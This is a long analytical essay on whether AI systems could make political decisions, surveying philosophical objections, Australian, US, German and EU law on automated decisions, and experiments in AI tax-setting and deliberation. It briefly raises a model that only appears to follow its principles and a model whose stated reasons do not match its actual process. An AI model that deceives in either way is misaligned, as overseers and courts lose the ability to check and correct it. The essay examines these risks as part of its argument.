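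The remaining argument is based on self-determination. On this view, people have an interest in seeing their society as something they have made, and they would feel alienated from laws that did not come from their own agency, even if the laws served them well. Lechterman is unsure how important this interest is. Many people might give it up for a large reduction in injustice, and someone imprisoned by an unjust government could reasonably do so.

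A sceptic could add that one vote among millions hardly makes anyone the author of a law. A New Yorker who opposed the toll has to live with it under either system. But in a democracy she can try to persuade other voters and reopen the question, while under the algocrat there would be nobody to persuade. Self-determination also allows a good deal of delegation, since people can choose to let a machine set the toll, but it is much harder to reconcile with a choice they could never take back.

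### Letting the public write the principles

People could share in authorship by writing the machine's principles. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) builds on Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Abiri thinks a written list makes a system's values easier to debate, but a company that writes the list alone is, in his view, asking the public to trust it with political choices.

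Abiri would instead have citizens draft the document through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. The state would require or strongly encourage developers to train all leading models in its jurisdiction on it, including models for private use. This would be a practical way to implement Sætra's main safeguard, human control of goals.

It would not explain particular decisions, because public principles do not show how a model applied them. The principles would also leave many choices open. Under "Protect people who have no alternative to driving", a system would have to consider night workers, but could still set their discount at 30% or 60%. National constitutions have the same problem, and courts spend decades interpreting them. Abiri includes AI courts in his plan, so he does not expect the text to be enough. He also assumes that the training works. If a model only appeared to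 follow the principles, writing them would not give the public control over its decisions.

### What a flawless machine would still lack

Several of these philosophical objections concern institutional obstacles. When no one is responsible for the machine's decisions, a government can name an official or appoint a council to answer for them. A state could also reduce the power of the machine's makers through public ownership or independent control of the settings. Both problems would remain even if the machine decided well. Where secrecy laws prevent people from examining a system, the obstacle is legal. Legislators can repeal those laws, but a neural network would still be hard to understand.

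The complaint that machines lack morality mostly disappears if the machine's decisions are morally flawless. Aristotle's objection remains, but how serious it is depends on how much people need politics and how much of it they would keep under machine rule.

Estlund's objection and the appeal to self-determination, like the New Yorker's objection about legitimacy, are moral claims about who has the right to decide. They fit none of the three kinds of obstacle, and they would apply even to a flawless machine. People who authorised a machine but kept the right to dismiss it would sometimes dismiss one that was right, and anyone who takes self-determination seriously has to accept that.

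Another problem with the thought experiments is that readers know the algocrat is perfect because Lechterman says so, while the people living under it would have to find out. *Authority and Expertise* argues that following an expert is pointless if working out what the expert requires is as hard as judging the question oneself, and that citizens may have reason to follow different experts. A good record can solve this problem for forecasts. New Yorkers can check a traffic forecast by raising the toll to $15 and counting the cars, but they have no comparable way to check whether the machine gave the night workers' interests the weight they deserve. Part of the epistemic obstacle therefore returns even if the machine is flawless, because fallible people have to decide whether to trust it.

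## What constitutions, statutes and courts require

Legislators and judges have already had to decide how far to trust machines with public power, mostly in small matters such as tax debts and disability claims. Few of their rules forbid full automation outright. How much a rule limits automation also depends on whom it binds and how hard it is to change. A ban that parliament can lift with one vote is a much weaker obstacle than a constitutional clause.

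### What counts as a decision

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich that he owed $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer with the authority to do so spoke to Pintarich and the accountant, entered some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

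In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that the tax office had already waived the interest on his tax debt and could not change its mind. All three judges of the Federal Court of Australia thought the office's letter naturally read as a waiver, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as some outward sign of it. The officer had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare.

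Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. He saw no difference between this case and one in which an official dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. Letting officials disown a letter by pointing to what they had been thinking would cause confusion, he reasoned, and the bank had relied on this letter too. Kerr added that government computers already made many decisions without human thought, so the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, which Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls a missed opportunity.

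The software in this case was a letter template, not AI, but the majority's test would also apply to a much more capable system. Agencies can still automate under this test, but the output may have no legal effect if nobody has reached a conclusion, and in this case the taxpayer bore the cost. The majority accepted that the test might not suit every context. It also concerns what counts as a decision under a particular tax statute, so Parliament can replace it with an ordinary Act.

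American courts, by contrast, require officials to consider the evidence before deciding, but seldom check that they did. In 1936, in a case about the maximum fees that the secretary of agriculture had set for livestock agents in Kansas City, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Five years later, in the same dispute, it held that lawyers should not have questioned the secretary about how he reached his decision. If the MTA's board approved a machine's toll without looking at it, an opponent who sued under a similar rule would find this hard to prove.

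### Treating a computer's output as an official's decision

A parliament can avoid the mental-process test by passing a law that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Australia did this for social security in 2001, when it let the head of the department "arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) reports 46 instances of Acts that authorise automated decisions, in fields that include migration, aged care and biosecurity. Most of the systems are simple and apply fixed rules, such as a formula for calculating a payment.

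The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, sets two conditions for systems that make decisions under legislation. The system needs express authority from Parliament, and the law must make a natural person, identified by job title, ultimately responsible. The note weakens the second condition by allowing an agency with its own legal personality to fill this role.

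These laws establish who is responsible for a decision, but they don't require anyone to consider it. The agency that runs Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, processes over 660,000 claims a day, or nearly eight a second. Computers already handle many of them. A chief executive can be legally responsible for all of those decisions without knowing about any particular decision.

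In 2026 the government went further with a bill on this scheme, which Parliament has since passed (Australian Department of Health, *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*). The department's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says that computers may take actions that involve discretion, evaluative judgement or even forming "a state of mind". This sounds like a radical change from eight years earlier, when Pintarich lost because an officer had not formed the right state of mind.

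The procedure is much more cautious than the wording suggests. Before a computer may exercise discretion, the chief executive must publish a decision tree. The tree sets out the circumstances in which the answer is always yes and those in which it is always no, and a person decides every other case. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect. For example, a program could approve a piece of equipment if it costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. In effect, the chief executive exercises the discretion once, in advance, and the computer applies the result. A language model that may answer the same question differently each time could not take over the job of applying the tree, although it might help to detect the circumstances.

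Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, still call the bill radical because, to their knowledge, no Australian law had expressly let automated systems make discretionary decisions before. Officials have discretion partly so that they can avoid unfair results when a general rule fits a case badly. Brennan and colleagues doubt that a program could do this for people whose disabilities vary so much. They would allow automated discretion only when it clearly benefits the person concerned. They also object that only the chief executive, not ordinary staff, could replace a computer's mistaken decision with a better one.

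Their strongest objection is that the minister can add to the list of provisions open to automation, so the whole scheme could in theory be automated. The minister must consider automated discretion appropriate, and Parliament can strike down the addition, but no new Act is needed, so the limit on automation is fairly easy to move. In July 2026 the House of Representatives added some protection, summarised in the Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment* (2026). The agency must publish certain automation arrangements seven days before they start, and an independent reviewer will examine the whole reform in 2029, although automation is not on the list of subjects for that review. None of the Senate's changes, set out in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment* (2026), concern automation.

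The same bill separates applying prices from setting them, a distinction that would be useful in New York. Computers may check claims against the maximum prices for disability support. The minister, an elected politician, must set those prices, because the power to automate covers only the chief executive's actions. The agency gives advice, and Parliament receives that advice or a summary of it.

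Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. In 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended that the government consider one. In July 2026 the government announced that the attorney-general would develop a framework (Pollock 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, including a power to override them, and create a right to a fast review (Chaney 2026, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*). Under a narrower rule that starts on 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must use their privacy policies to disclose their use of automated decisions (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, *Automated decision-making*).

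Under Australia's constitution, only courts can settle what a statute means, and they do not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous one. Huggins points out in *Addressing Disconnection* that programmers who turn a statute into code have to guess how a court would read it. They cannot ask a court in advance, because courts rule only on actual disputes, and by the time one rules, the system may have repeated a mistake thousands of times. The statutes also change often. Parliament amended the main social security Act about once a month between 2013 and 2017. None of this forbids automation, but because the courts' role is constitutional, Parliament could not use an ordinary Act to give a machine final authority over what the law means.

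### The American argument that machine learning fits existing law

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that federal agencies' use of machine learning "can comfortably fit" within existing constitutional and administrative law (quoted in Huggins). They considered systems that help make general rules as well as systems that decide individual cases, so their argument is closer to politics than most legal writing on automation.

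The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal laws. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Coglianese and Lehr thought machine learning would pass this test easily, because somebody has to write the system's objective function with mathematical precision, while courts have accepted guidance as vague as "the public interest". Judges are more suspicious when Congress gives power to private companies, which may use it against their competitors. Coglianese and Lehr argued that this concern does not apply to an algorithm, because it has no interests of its own.

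A precise formula does not satisfy the doctrine by itself, because the principle has to come from Congress. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* that an agency cannot make an unlimited grant of power constitutional by choosing its own limits. If a statute names two goals and an engineer decides how to trade one for the other, the resulting precise formula comes from the engineer rather than Congress. This objection rarely wins, since courts require so little of Congress. The argument about precision also does not apply to language models. An agency that asked one to set a toll would have no formula to show the judge, and would have to rely on whatever guidance the statute gave.

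New York's courts are stricter with the state's own agencies. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a smoking ban because a public health council had weighed health against business interests with hardly any guidance from the legislature. The toll is less vulnerable to this challenge because legislators approved the scheme and expressly let the authority set the price. But the case shows that a court may object when an agency makes a political trade-off, whether a person or a machine does the weighing.

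Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron raised a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures gave agencies so much power largely because they employ experts who can use judgement and respond to new circumstances. An agency that hands its judgement to software it does not understand loses much of the justification for its power. This argument is strong against the crude benefits software that Calo and Citron discuss, but weaker against a system with more knowledge than the agency's staff. The staff would still need enough expertise to notice the system's mistakes.

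Due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment, binds the states as well as the federal government. To decide how much procedure someone is due, courts weigh what that person could lose, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards and the cost to the government. Coglianese and Lehr argued that an accurate algorithm does well on this test because it makes fewer errors. The test can also count against an inaccurate one. In 2016 a federal judge found that Idaho's formula for setting the support budgets of adults with developmental disabilities was so unreliable that using it violated due process. A low average error rate also doesn't much help someone who thinks the system got her case wrong and cannot find out how it worked.

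Agencies must also give reasons. Coglianese and Lehr thought they could do so by explaining what a system was built to achieve, what data it used and how they had tested it. This seems adequate for a traffic forecast. For a choice between night workers and subway riders, the people who picked the system's objective would have to explain why they picked it. The gap between a language model's explanation and the process behind its decision could also matter in court. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back a plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the official reason appeared contrived. A court might well treat a machine's after-the-fact reasons the same way if someone could show that they didn't match the actual process.

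### What the Supreme Court has changed since 2017

The nondelegation part of the argument still holds up fairly well. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court kept the intelligible-principle test and upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private company to estimate how much money the fund needs, which the Court accepted because the commission keeps the power to decide. Yet under the commission's rules, the company's projections count as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days. This arrangement resembles an automated system that acts unless a person stops it, so the ruling may leave room for a good deal of automation.

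Giving a machine the final decision would be harder to defend legally. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges could not make final decisions for the executive branch unless a superior appointed by the president with the Senate's consent could review those decisions. A federal agency would probably also need someone with the power to review its machine's decisions, though the ruling doesn't require that person to review every one.

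The Court has made it harder for agencies to rely on old statutes for authority to automate decisions. Until 2024, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended this practice, so an agency can no longer expect deference when it claims that "the Secretary shall determine" allows software to make the determination. The Court has also required clear authority for powers of great economic or political importance, and in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) it ruled that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs. The reasoning in these cases suggests that judges would be sceptical of an agency that claimed a statute from 1970 lets an AI regulate.

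Congress could meet that objection by passing a clear statute. A statute could not override due process or the rules on appointing officers, because these are constitutional, and an amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. But these rules require fair procedures and a responsible superior, and a carefully designed automated system might provide both. American law therefore leaves more room for automated administration than one might expect, as long as Congress explicitly authorizes it.

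### Germany's limit on discretion and its chain of authorisation

Germany comes closest to an outright ban on automated administrative decisions. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is the room an official has to judge whether a case meets a vague condition, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. A machine could therefore issue parking permits to all residents of a certain street, but it could not decide whether to close a noisy bar.

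The section binds public authorities when they decide particular cases. Because it is part of an ordinary federal Act, more specific laws override it. For example, German tax offices may assess tax entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. A simple majority in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, could go further and let machines exercise discretion. One way to start would be to follow the Australian model of a published decision tree.

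Under Article 20 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, all state authority comes from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court has concluded that an unbroken chain of authorisation must connect the people with anyone who exercises that authority. Voters elect the Bundestag, the Bundestag elects the chancellor, the chancellor chooses the ministers, and the ministers appoint officials and give them instructions. In 1995 the court objected to a law in the state of Schleswig-Holstein that gave councils of public employees too much say over official business. The employees were competent, but they did not answer to parliament for those decisions.

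It is less clear how the chain applies to machines. A computer that calculates tax does not break the chain, because it is a tool used by an official who belongs to it. A system that chose between the interests of drivers and subway riders would be closer to the employees' councils, since no voter, member of parliament or minister would have made the choice. A defender could reply that the Bundestag had authorised the system by law and could switch it off. This reply has some force, because the court looks at the overall strength of the connection and accepts that laws and instructions contribute to it. But the connection would be weak if ministers could not set the system's goals or understand it well enough to intervene.

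This rule is very hard to change because Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects the basic principles in Article 20. Even a unanimous parliament could not abolish those principles; only a new constitution could. The rule is therefore an exception to the definition of a legal obstacle as one that legislators can repeal.

In 2009 the court held that Germany's use of voting computers in the 2005 national election was unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. It did not need to find that the machines had miscounted any votes. This standard applies to elections, and the court has never required every tax formula to meet it. But if it applied the same reasoning to choosing national policy, an AI system whose workings the public cannot follow could fail, even if it were very accurate.

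### What European Union law adds

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds companies as well as governments. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore usually allow itself to automate such decisions by passing a law.

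The EU's Court of Justice has read the article broadly. In 2023 it held that a German company's credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it to accept or refuse a customer. The ruling closes a loophole in which a human formally decides but in fact follows the machine. In 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the system actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

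The best-known European rule on automated decisions protects individuals whose data a system processes. A driver could probably invoke a rule of this kind if a computer wrongly fined her. It would be much harder to use against a machine that set the same toll for everyone, because that decision does not depend on her data. The more political a decision is, the less likely it is to be about a particular person, so the rule hardly applies to the most political decisions.

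Lawmakers can also loosen the rule. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but a 2025 Act replaced its version of Article 22 with one that permits most fully automated decisions if there are safeguards, such as a way to get a human to intervene. The European Commission proposed a milder rewording for the EU in November 2025.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of the temptation to trust it too much. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. For most systems, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each decision, so oversight by an engineer who can stop the system might be enough. Evidence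 from working systems is needed to show whether human reviewers check what they are supposed to check.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

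The list of high-risk uses includes systems that decide on public benefits, help judges apply the law or try to influence how people vote. It does not include writing laws or running a government department. The drafters presumably left these out because other rules already reserve them for people.

### Who may make laws and hold office

Most of the rules so far govern administrative decisions. If an official treats someone unfairly, a court can ask for reasons, order a hearing or set the decision aside. People affected by general policy are protected differently. Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without giving the owners a hearing, and in 1915 the US Supreme Court found no violation of due process. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule affects so many people, their rights are protected "by their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule."

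A New Yorker who dislikes the toll is in the same position. She has no right to a hearing because she can vote against the governor or the legislators who supported it. If a machine set the toll and nobody she could vote for could overrule it, the Court's reason for denying her a hearing would no longer apply. Courts could then give every driver a hearing, but this would be too slow to be practical, and it would replace an argument about what the city should do with thousands about individual drivers.

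Constitutions protect political power mainly through rules on who may vote and hold office. A member of the US House of Representatives must be at least 25 and have been a citizen for seven years. An Australian minister can serve for no more than three months without a seat in parliament. German ministers swear an oath, and members of the Bundestag answer only to their conscience. These rules were meant to exclude foreigners, children and royal favourites, but they also exclude computers. Albania's AI minister has tested rules of this kind and led to a court ruling in October 2026.

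Giving AI systems legal personality would not make them eligible for political office. Companies have been legal persons for centuries and can own property and sue, but they cannot sit in parliament. A legislature would have to change the eligibility rules. This would take a constitutional amendment in the United States but, at least in theory, only an ordinary Act of Parliament in Britain, which has no single constitutional document.

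But these rules limit who can hold office more effectively than they limit who makes the decisions, so a machine could acquire much of a politician's power without holding any office. A member of parliament who always votes as a language model advises is still a qualified member, and the resulting laws are valid, because courts do not examine how members made up their minds. Administrative law is stricter with ministers exercising statutory powers. They must consider the case for themselves and may not simply follow orders, but the livestock dispute shows that it can be hard to prove they did not do this. Parliaments also delegate much rule-making to agencies, whose staff need not be elected.

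### Whether the law is the real obstacle

When a government wants to automate administration, the law usually delays it for a while and is then relaxed. Australia authorised computer decisions a quarter of a century ago, Britain loosened its version of Article 22, and the EU postponed Article 14 before it ever applied. This partly supports the view that law is the main thing keeping machines out of government, and that politicians would only have to pass the right amendments.

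Some rules also rest on assumptions that may no longer hold. German legislators excluded discretionary decisions from automation when most government software followed fixed rules and could not account for unusual circumstances. A current language model can identify from a bar owner's letter that the noise came from a one-off wedding. If tests showed that such systems handled unusual cases as well as officials do, the exclusion would need another justification.

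Other rules have a purpose that would remain even if they were repealed. Suppose New York's legislature provided that any price set by an AI system counts as a decision of the MTA's board. The price would then be legally valid, but if a night worker sued, a judge could still ask why it was $12, and the board would have to justify a choice that none of its members had made. The legislature could also abolish the duty to give reasons. That duty is meant to let the worker find out whether the system overlooked people like her, and without it she would have no way to do so.

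The same is true of the rules on who may hold office. Legislators have changed them many times, for example to admit women and to lower the voting age. The people they had excluded were already living under the laws and so had a strong claim to help make them. A toll system has no such claim, because it does not pay the toll or lose its job because of one. An amendment could give it a seat, but it would still have no stake in the result, and voters could not punish it for a bad decision because it would have nothing for them to take away.

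The German constitution does not let any majority override this kind of reason. Most other countries leave it to politics, so protection there depends on people's willingness to defend it. A government that wanted to automate political decisions would probably not start by amending the constitution, because it could keep every minister in place, install a system that drafts the decisions, and give the ministers less and less time to read the drafts.

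## Experiments and simulations in which AI does part of the work of politics

Researchers have tested AI on several jobs that go into political decisions, such as setting tax rates, designing rules that people will vote for, writing statements that opponents can accept, and predicting how a citizen would vote. Many of the results are impressive. But in each experiment it matters who chose the goal, because a system can do very well at a task after someone else has made the political choices.

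### Setting taxes in a simulated economy

Income tax suits an experiment because economists already have a theory to compare the AI's tax rates with. High rates raise money to share out but give people less reason to work. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the rates that best balance these effects, given how strongly incomes respond to tax.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) let an AI planner set tax rates in a small artificial economy. The taxpayers were also programs, which gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. More skilled builders earned more per house. The planner and the taxpayers learned by reinforcement learning, trying things out and repeating what scored well. A taxpayer's score rose with income and fell with labour. The planner could change the rates once a year for ten simulated years, and the taxpayers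 shared the revenue equally.

The researchers first tried a simpler economy in which each taxpayer makes a single decision. Saez's formula gives the right answer there, and the planner found nearly the same rates by itself. In the trading economy with four taxpayers, the planner beat the Saez tax by over 8% on one measure of welfare and over 12% on another. With ten taxpayers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The comparison was fair because the researchers had searched for the best-performing version of the Saez tax. The formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led him to buy less wood, so the poor gatherers also earned less.

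The researchers chose both measures of welfare. One averages everyone's well-being but gives low earners more weight, and the other multiplies equality by productivity. The choice of measure affected which existing tax looked better. A simplified version of the American tax schedule always did worse than the Saez tax on the first measure, but often did better on the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that the ranking depends on the measure and on people responding only in ways that the model includes. A real builder could, for example, emigrate or vote for a party that promised to abolish the tax.

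A finance minister might also struggle to defend the planner's tax rates. In the economy with four taxpayers, the rates were highest for middle incomes and lower for those above and below. Zheng and colleagues say that such schedules cannot be explained intuitively, and they do not consider the results ready for use in real policy.

More recent simulations use language models. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small model plays both the planner and 100 American workers, who have short biographies and incomes that follow census data. The planner proposes changes to the seven federal tax brackets, observes the effect on welfare and tries again. Its final schedule raised welfare by 93% compared with the actual American one. The researchers then tried small changes to that schedule, in the spirit of Saez's method, and reached 114%. They write in the abstract that the planner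 improves on Saez's solutions, but the schedule based on his method did better in both reported comparisons.

The 93% is also hard to interpret. A worker's score drops sharply if the language model playing that worker is dissatisfied with the tax, and the biographies partly determine who is dissatisfied. For example, an entrepreneur's biography includes the view that higher taxes feel like a punishment for success. The simulation therefore starts with built-in political opinions, and it cannot show how many real entrepreneurs share this view or whether they would change their minds.

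Karten and colleagues also let the workers, which were language models, elect their planner. The familiar problem of a majority that helps itself appeared in a society of three, where two workers kept putting each other in charge and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the leadership changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's tax policy.

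*TaxAgent* (2025) reports that another planner based on a language model made its simulated society more equal without much loss of productivity. Here too, people set the goal of balancing equality and productivity. These studies suggest that AI can search through tax policies well and take account of reactions that a formula misses. Only evidence from real economies can show whether real taxpayers would behave like the simulated ones.

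### A country as the laboratory

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a state whose AI system tests tax policies on the real population rather than in a simulation, measures how people respond and keeps adjusting the rules. This would address the worry about artificial taxpayers, because the system would learn from the people it taxes.

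The thought experiment assumes a broad political consensus that the state should reduce economic inequality. Mökander and Schroeder admit that such a consensus is highly unlikely. Policymakers would also have to decide how to measure inequality, which taxes and exemptions the system could change, and what data it could see.

The measure of inequality could itself lead to bad decisions. A common one, the Gini index, is 0 when everyone has the same income. Three people who earn $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000 have a Gini index of about 0.22. If a ruinous tax left each of them with $15,000, the index would fall to 0, and a system designed only to minimize the index would score this as a complete success. Mökander and Schroeder would prevent this with a further constraint, such as a rule that protects the worst off, which people would also have to choose.

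They are more interested in what would go wrong if the system worked perfectly. It would pursue equality at the expense of other values, such as people's freedom to use their own money. It would override citizens' sense of what they owe each other, since the state would treat each taxpayer as a source of revenue and an experimental subject. It could also undermine the idea that people decide for themselves how to live. If it learned how to change taxpayers' attitudes, it would in practice shape the goals of politics, although its official task was only to find the means.

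Governments already run policy trials, and they tax cigarettes partly to change what people want. The imagined system would do both continuously and far more effectively, but inefficiency sometimes protects people. Officials apply many laws unevenly, and Mökander and Schroeder suspect that citizens would be less comfortable with their laws if a machine enforced every one exactly.

They also see a benefit in optimising taxes, because a government would have to write down its goal and the public could then argue about it. This is a good reason to ask politicians for a precise goal even if AI never sets taxes.

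### A rule that players voted for

Researchers can tell a system to find whatever people will vote for, instead of choosing a measure of welfare. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this with an investment game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Four players receive coins in every round, and one of them usually gets more than the others. Each player secretly decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then determines how the players share it.

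Suppose a rich player with 10 coins puts in 5, and three poor players with 4 coins each put in all 4. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Three well-known principles would divide it as follows:

| Principle | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to the coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

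Each principle has a weakness. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, so contributions fall over time. Paying players according to how many coins they put in encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the original inequality. Paying them according to the fraction of their own coins they put in helps the poor players but gives the rich player little reason to contribute.

The researchers recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. An AI system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. The researchers tested that rule on new people and used the data to improve the imitations. In the final experiments, real players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule for ten rounds each, then voted on which to play under again for real money.

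The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment by coins and 54.5% against payment by fraction. When the starting inequality was greatest, it won 47.4% against payment by fraction, which is too close to half to count as a defeat. The rule was mostly a version of payment by fraction, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins.

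To check whether people could find an equally good rule, the researchers trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour, paid them £2 for each vote they won, and let them divide the fund themselves. Among 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule. The human referees had not rewarded poor players enough for giving generously from the little they had. The AI therefore had an advantage on a question of fairness, but over people with brief training rather than experienced politicians.

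The researchers also trained a second AI system on players who only maximised their own winnings. It favoured the three poor players, but the real rich players then stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. In the end, 57.2% of the participants preferred the first rule, even though favouring the poor players looks like a good way to win an election. The first system did better because it had learned how actual people react when they feel badly treated.

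Winning votes is a more open goal than reducing inequality because voters decide what they like, but the researchers still chose the game, the players and majority rule. The poor always outnumbered the rich, so a rule that pleased the majority also tended to help the disadvantaged. In a society where the disadvantaged are a minority, the same method could harm them. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest building in protection for minorities. They also say that their results do not support "AI government", and that elected representatives should decide whether to adopt what the method produces.

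The players never had to argue about what the fund was for. They had no schools to build or past wrongs to put right, and the result stopped affecting anyone who disliked it within half an hour.

### Statements that a group can accept

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built, comes closer to political argument. Its name refers to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

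1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements, for example 32, that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the best drafts to the group.
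5. The members choose one and criticise it, and the machine writes new drafts that take account of the criticism.

The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those written by people playing the role of mediator, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's version. The human mediators took several minutes, compared with seconds for the machine. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the researchers obtained similar results with a representative sample of the British population.

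The result weakens the claim that AI cannot handle ambiguity. Participants gave their views in their own words, and nobody had to reduce a view on the voting age to a score before the machine could use it. But a statement that everyone accepts may leave the decision open. New Yorkers might all agree that the toll should be fair to people who work at night and still disagree about whether those workers should pay $9 or $3.

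The designers set agreement as the machine's goal. Palomo Hernández examines the norms and values that went into its design. Someone has to decide, for example, how much weight to give a minority. In the experiments, the first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised drafts gave the minority more weight. Tessler and colleagues say that designers could deliberately adjust the system to amplify minorities. That might be a good idea, but people disagree about such choices when they write constitutions.

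Sætra, who defended the magical decision box, is much more critical of this machine. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he imagines people sitting alone in pods and talking only to the machine. He denies that this is deliberation and fears that the result is a "consensus machine". People learn to respect their opponents partly by arguing with them, and the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or understand each other better.

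*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises two criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas did not treat consensus as the purpose of discussion, so a machine that maximises agreement may work against the kind of discussion he had in mind. Oleart and Palomo Hernández see the machine as technological solutionism that takes the conflict out of politics and bypasses the parties, unions and movements through which people organise.

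Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet may build less trust and empathy, but say that researchers still have to find out whether a good proposal depends on either. People may also be franker when they write privately, since nobody can judge them. The machine need not hide conflict, because it could report where a group disagrees as well as where it agrees. This would give the members an agenda for their next discussion. Its statements are meant as proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject, not as binding policy.

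This answers the complaint about false consensus fairly well, but only if designers build the machine to report disagreement. It is a much weaker answer to Oleart and Palomo Hernández. If tenants lose every dispute over rent because they have no organisation, a statement that they and their landlords both endorse will not give them more power.

Tessler and colleagues would like to use the method with far more people, since the original groups had at most five members. For example, 1,000 residents could form 100 groups of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each group, then for each cluster of ten groups, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could check the statement at each stage. Nobody knows how well this would work when something is at stake, because participants might exaggerate their views to pull the statement towards their position. They had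 little reason to do so in the experiment, where the statements changed no law.

### Standing in for citizens

Even with a fast mediator, people have to read, write and come back for another round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this work as the remaining limit on participation and explores letting AI representatives deliberate in people's place. Such a representative would need accurate information about its owner's views.

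Gudino and colleagues, including Hidalgo, tested whether language models could predict people's political choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained the models on the choices of half the volunteers. They then asked the models to predict which proposals the other half had picked, based on each person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

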